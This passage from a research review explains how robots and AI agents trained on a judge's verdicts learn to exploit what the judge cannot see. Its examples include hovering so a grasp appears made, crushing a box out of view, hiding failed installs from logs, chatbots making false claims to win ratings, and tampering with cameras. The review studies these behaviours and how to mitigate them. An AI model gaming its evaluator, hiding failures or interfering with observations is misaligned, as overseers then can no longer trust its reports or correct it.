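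*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) varied ability more directly by weakening a single judge, turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Additional debate rounds helped the weakened judge more than the normal one. A robot experiment could do the same by limiting a judge's time or reasoning while keeping the recording unchanged.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each of the 507 human participants judged only one debate, so that one debate couldn't influence answers about another. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

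People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It didn't improve in a second group, who questioned a single AI model that argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This group is a useful control because answering a second time could by itself have raised accuracy. Among AI judges that weren't instructed to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

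Carro and colleagues didn't hide an article from the judges, and they describe the difference between judges and debaters as one of capability. But the human judges probably also lacked facts that the debaters knew, whereas the AI judges already answered about 85% of the questions correctly. Comparing people with AI models therefore doesn't cleanly separate missing information from lower capability. Giving another group of people a short factual article instead of a debate would help show how much of the human judges' improvement came from the information alone.

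### The missing experiment on physical tasks

No published study appears to have run the full design on physical tasks. Pathak and Krishna varied the channels, but their judges were AI models that had to name the cause of a known failure. Albergoni and colleagues compared viewers with different lifting experience, but everyone watched the same silent clips. The music researchers varied the channels for human judges without crossing them with training, a written criterion and unlimited time.

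A smaller version of the experiment could begin with the contact signals that *FailBench* left out. One of its sources, REASSEMBLE, contains 516 labeled failures. Using all of them and an equal number of successes would reduce the margin of error on that dataset from about nine points to about three for each channel, if the segments were independent. The experimenters would first need to find out how the original researchers identified failures. If the original researchers used the force readings, the segments would need new labels before the experiment could test the value of force.

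## What happens when a robot is trained on verdicts from a partial view?

Training a robot on a judge's verdicts changes the behavior being judged, so an error rate that is minor in a test on fixed episodes can grow. If the judge wrongly approves one episode in a hundred, training rewards whatever the robot did in that episode. The robot then does it more often, receives more mistaken approvals, and may end up doing little else. OpenAI's grasping illusion is a likely example.

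### Three grasping policies

Suppose a robot has to grasp and hold a stiff cardboard box without breaking the glass part inside. One policy grips the box normally. Another hovers its hand between the box and the front camera. A third squeezes so hard that the box rarely slips, but the glass always breaks and the damage can't be seen from outside.

| Policy | Really succeeds | Looks successful from the front | Looks successful from front and side | Looks successful with both views and grip force |
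|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal grip | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hovering | 0% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Crushing | 0% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

If training selects the policy that looks successful most often, the robot learns to hover when the judge has only the front camera. A side camera shows the gap between hand and box, so hovering no longer looks successful, but crushing then looks successful 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the normal grip. The robot still never delivers an intact part. The normal grip wins only when the judge has the grip-force reading.

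A test before training would have ranked the two sensors differently. Suppose the untrained robot grips normally in 88 of 100 episodes, hovers in 10 and crushes in 2, and the judge is always right about normal grips. With the front camera, the judge is wrong in 10 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.90 = 11.3 episodes on average. The side camera lowers this to 1.8, and the force reading removes the rest. The side camera therefore seems about five times as useful as the force sensor. After training, adding the side camera has raised real success by nothing, and adding the force sensor has raised it by 60 points. (The force sensor would have been enough without the side camera, since a hovering hand grips nothing.)

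So a sensor's value, as measured on a fixed set of episodes, may change once a robot trains on the resulting verdicts. How much it changes depends on which behaviors the robot can discover during training. A robot that never happens to squeeze hard may never learn to crush objects, and the side camera would then be at least as useful as the test suggested.

### True return and apparent return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general model of this problem. Each episode s has a return G(s), its total value to the judge if the judge knew everything that happened. A policy's true return, J, is the average of G over the episodes it produces. But the judge receives only a recording o, forms a belief B(s | o) about which episode lies behind it, and values the recording at the average return under that belief. When comparing two recordings, the judge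 follows the preference model that OpenAI and DeepMind's researchers used in 2017, except that expected returns replace actual ones. A system that trains on these choices as if the judge had seen everything learns the wrong return function, namely

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

where o is the recording of episode s, and the sum runs over every episode s′ that the judge considers possible. The policy then maximizes the average of G_obs. This average is the apparent return, J_obs. In the grasping example, an intact, held box has a return of 1 and everything else has 0, so J is the real success rate and J_obs the apparent one.

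Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates a policy's episodes, and E⁻ the average amount by which the judge underestimates them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Training can therefore raise J_obs by improving the behavior, by increasing overestimation, or by reducing underestimation. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this goes wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

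- Deceptive inflation: the learned policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. Hovering has an E⁺ of 0.95, compared with zero for the normal grip, and it looks better. The term doesn't imply that the robot intends to deceive anyone.
- Overjustification: the learned policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It gives up real performance to make its good work visible.

For an example of overjustification, suppose the best grip succeeds 80% of the time but looks successful only 50% of the time, because the hand often hides the box. Another policy turns the box toward the camera after each grasp and sometimes drops it, so it both succeeds and looks successful 65% of the time. Training favors the second policy, which gives the judge better information but makes the robot succeed less often than it would with the best grip.

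Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes apparent return but not true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly optimal policy that doesn't also maximize apparent return. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either E⁺ has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ has fallen, which is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result in terms of size: a worse policy can look optimal only if its gain in evaluation error is at least as large as its loss in true return. Hovering meets this condition because it loses 0.60 in true return and gains 0.95 in error.

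The theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation, although different states may produce identical ones. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, a training process that finds the policy that looks best to the judge, and a single judge with fixed values who chooses according to the preference model. Real training falls short of the optimum and real judges are less consistent, so the theorem shows what training rewards but doesn't predict how closely a particular robot's behavior will match it.

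The judge's beliefs are also assumed to stay the same while the policy changes. This matters because J_obs would equal J if the judge knew exactly which policy produced the recordings and reasoned perfectly. For example, a judge who knows that a robot always hovers gives it no credit for appearing to grasp. A real judge may notice the trick partway through training, but only after seeing some evidence of it.

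### Trusting and suspicious judges

Lang and colleagues show that general suspicion is a poor substitute for knowing what happened, using the example of a software assistant that installs a driver and may then try to install a second program. In their experiments, a successful second installation scores 10 points more than stopping after the driver, a failure that appears in the log scores 5 less, and a failure that the assistant hides from the log scores 6 less. When the log doesn't mention the second program, the judge assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the assistant never having tried.

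The judge therefore values a silent log at −6p and a visible failure at −5. Hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever

6p < 5, or p < 83%

so a judge who is 80% sure of a cover-up still rewards one. A judge with p = 90% does remove the incentive to hide failures, but creates another problem. Suppose the second installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver. The judge values the resulting silent log at −5.4. Trying and showing the result is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, which looks better, so the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail. This is overjustification. A judge of robots who assumes the worst whenever a hand blocks the camera could similarly teach a robot to choose clumsy grips that stay in view.

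### Recovering the true return

If the training system knows what the judge believes on seeing each recording, it can sometimes work backward from the judge's choices to the true return. Suppose the judge can't tell a grasp from a hover in one kind of clip and gives each a probability of 50%. Measured against an obvious miss, which counts as zero, the judge's choices imply that the clip is worth 0.5. If a grasp is worth g and a hover h, then

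0.5g + 0.5h = 0.5

This fits a judge who values a grasp at 1 and a hover at 0, but also one who values a grasp at 0 and a hover at 1. More comparisons of the same kind only measure the 0.5 more precisely. Now suppose another camera angle leaves the judge 90% sure of a grasp, and the choices imply a value of 0.9 for those clips. Then

0.9g + 0.1h = 0.9

and the two equations have only one solution, g = 1 and h = 0. The judge never saw a hover with certainty, yet the system could work out that hovering is worthless.

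Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the judge's choices leave undetermined about the return function. It consists of the changes to that function that some assignment of values to individual states could produce and that average to zero under every belief the judge forms. If the only such change is zero, the choices determine the return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Small errors in the beliefs attributed to the judge then cause only small errors in the recovered return. If there are other such changes, no amount of feedback of the same kind can remove the ambiguity, and a return function that fits all the choices may favor a very bad policy.

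The researchers tested the correction in four versions of the installation examples, with simulated judges. Ordinary training chose a suboptimal policy in all four, while training that accounted for the judge's beliefs chose the best policy in three and failed in the fourth because of the remaining ambiguity. One of the three successes also had remaining ambiguity, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. These were small problems in which the judge's beliefs were known exactly, so the results show that the method can work, but not that it would work with people watching a robot.

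Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model beliefs about features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, because people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of positions and contacts. In the 2017 case, a system given the information that the evaluators believed they had seen a grasp could credit grasping and not hovering. The true return can be recovered if the judge's beliefs across all recordings vary enough to separate the features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate these beliefs, but their paper is theoretical.

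Knowing that a grasp is worth 1 and a hover is worth 0 helps only if the training system can tell which one the robot did. A simulator can supply that fact, but on a real robot the system may have no better view than the judge.

### Robots trained on imperfect judges

In the clearest test on a physical task, a drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, training on Robometer's scores raised both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The mistake came from the judge's error, not from information missing from the recording, but the distinction hardly matters for training because the policy maximizes the judge's score whatever caused the mistake.

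Wrong-drawer episodes increased even though Robometer didn't score them above successes. They only had to score above the average episode. If training maximizes the score with a penalty for straying from the initial policy, the best solution has a known form:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(k · score)

where k is larger for stronger training. The table applies this to the initial policy, with the simplification that every episode of a given type receives that type's average score. I have set k to 2, which roughly reproduces the overall amount of change.

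| Outcome | Before training | Average score | Calculated after training | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 47.6% |

Training makes the robot open both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often, while failures that accomplish little become less common. With stronger training, the kind of episode that has the very highest scores becomes dominant. In a variant of the experiment where wrong-drawer episodes had the very highest scores, they became dominant and real success fell.

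The usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. The overall figure was high because most failures in the test were of other kinds, which Robometer easily distinguished from successes. The success rate rose during training, so it did not reveal the problem either.

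The effect carried over to a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of policy.

| Policy on the real arm | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered scores | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The last row shows a repair. After each simulated episode, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, rendered the pictures again and had Robometer score the new pictures. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have moved nothing. The repair removed part of the scene and added no new sensor, but it works only where someone can edit the scene, which in practice means training in simulation.

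Luo and colleagues also propose a check before training. The tester runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of wrong-object episodes with that of the episodes they could replace. This takes 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and not a similar decoy. The check flagged one of three arrangements, and training in that arrangement raised the share of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, decoy stacks disappeared. But the check can only assess behavior that the initial policy already shows, so it could miss a trick that the robot learns later.

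Training can also fail completely. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut using only an AI judge's verdicts. Over five runs, the judge's reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often marked attempts as successful too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the part.

To fix this, the researchers had a second AI model repeatedly rewrite the judge's task description, and they kept each version that did better on a few labeled demonstrations. They gave correct rejections 100 times the weight of correct approvals because a policy exploits false approvals. With this weighting, a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so they ran the search several times from different starting points to avoid ending up with such a judge. The improved instructions reduced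 the judge's errors, as cropping a video did, and this led to better policies in simulation and also worked for a real robot that put a lid on a pot.

A judge could limit the damage from a blocked view by reporting that it can't tell. But *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI judges on real-robot videos, and none signaled that the decisive view was missing. The survey also argues that the harder a policy is optimized against a judge, the more accurate the judge needs to be. Choosing the best of several finished episodes requires only that the judge rank them correctly, while training can steer the policy toward behavior that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

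There is good evidence that robots exploit a judge's errors. The switch from hovering to crushing is still only a prediction, because no published experiment appears to have trained the same robot on the same judge with and without an added sensor.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

A judge may do better by waiting to see what the behavior leads to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings can get higher ratings by raising false hopes, for example by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. In their method, an AI model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator then rates the advice knowing that outcome. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot's claims don't influence it, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating.

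The researchers trained the chatbots on feedback from a simulated evaluator, then tested them with 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

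The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a test that used only those ratings would not have distinguished a harmful adviser from a useful one.

In the box example, the method would have the judge rate the grasp after a simulated customer opens the box and finds the glass intact or broken. This requires a simulator that models the glass. The argument for tolerating an inaccurate simulation is weaker for robots. A shopping simulator can run without using what the chatbot said, but a physics simulator has to use the robot's actions, and training may lead the robot to actions whose consequences the simulator predicts wrongly. Opening a sample of real boxes would avoid this problem but take more work per episode.

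### When the robot can influence the readings

In Lang and colleagues' model, the judge's observations depend only on the state of the world. But a robot can also change the observations directly, for example by turning a camera or pressing a force sensor against the table to produce the expected reading. A robot may have reason to do this even if its goals aren't bad.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove otherwise. They study an assistant that shares a person's goals but has to learn what they are. The assistant interferes with an observation if it leaves the person with a garbled version of what another action would have shown, when both actions have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons why even this assistant might interfere:

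- To pass on private information. A robot that has felt a crack in one of two cups, and can't speak, might cover that cup's label so that the person takes the other.
- To learn what the person wants. If the robot hides the prices, the person's choice reveals which color they prefer.
- To make a decision easier. Someone who makes more mistakes when given every detail may choose better with fewer.

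The second reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they want, or acts in the way that is best for the two of them together. For the first reason, there is always an equally good joint strategy whose overall assistant policy involves no interference, but it may rely on signals that no person would naturally use. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones. A judge who doesn't know the policy has no assurance that their beliefs are well calibrated, and can't assume either that a blocked view is innocent or that it is a trick.

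*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more capable system that guards a diamond in a vault by choosing whichever actions it predicts will look good on camera. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The plans may be too complicated for people to tell which are which. The obvious response is to install more sensors, perhaps including cameras that watch each other.

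The three authors agree that independent sensors are worth having, but they give two reasons not to rely on them. A sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools all the sensors at once, even if they work against today's systems. The authors also consider it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than the system can get around them, because the system is still searching for plans that fool its overseers. They would prefer to train the system to report what its own predictions imply about whether the camera shows the truth, but they present how to do this as an open problem.

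This argument concerns systems that can plan around their sensors, and it is weaker for a robot arm that can't reach the camera and can change the force readings only by touching things. A new sensor can stop such a robot from using a particular trick, as the side camera did with hovering. To find out whether the robot has learned a different trick, testers need to examine new episodes from the trained policy using a check that played no part in the reward, such as opening the box.
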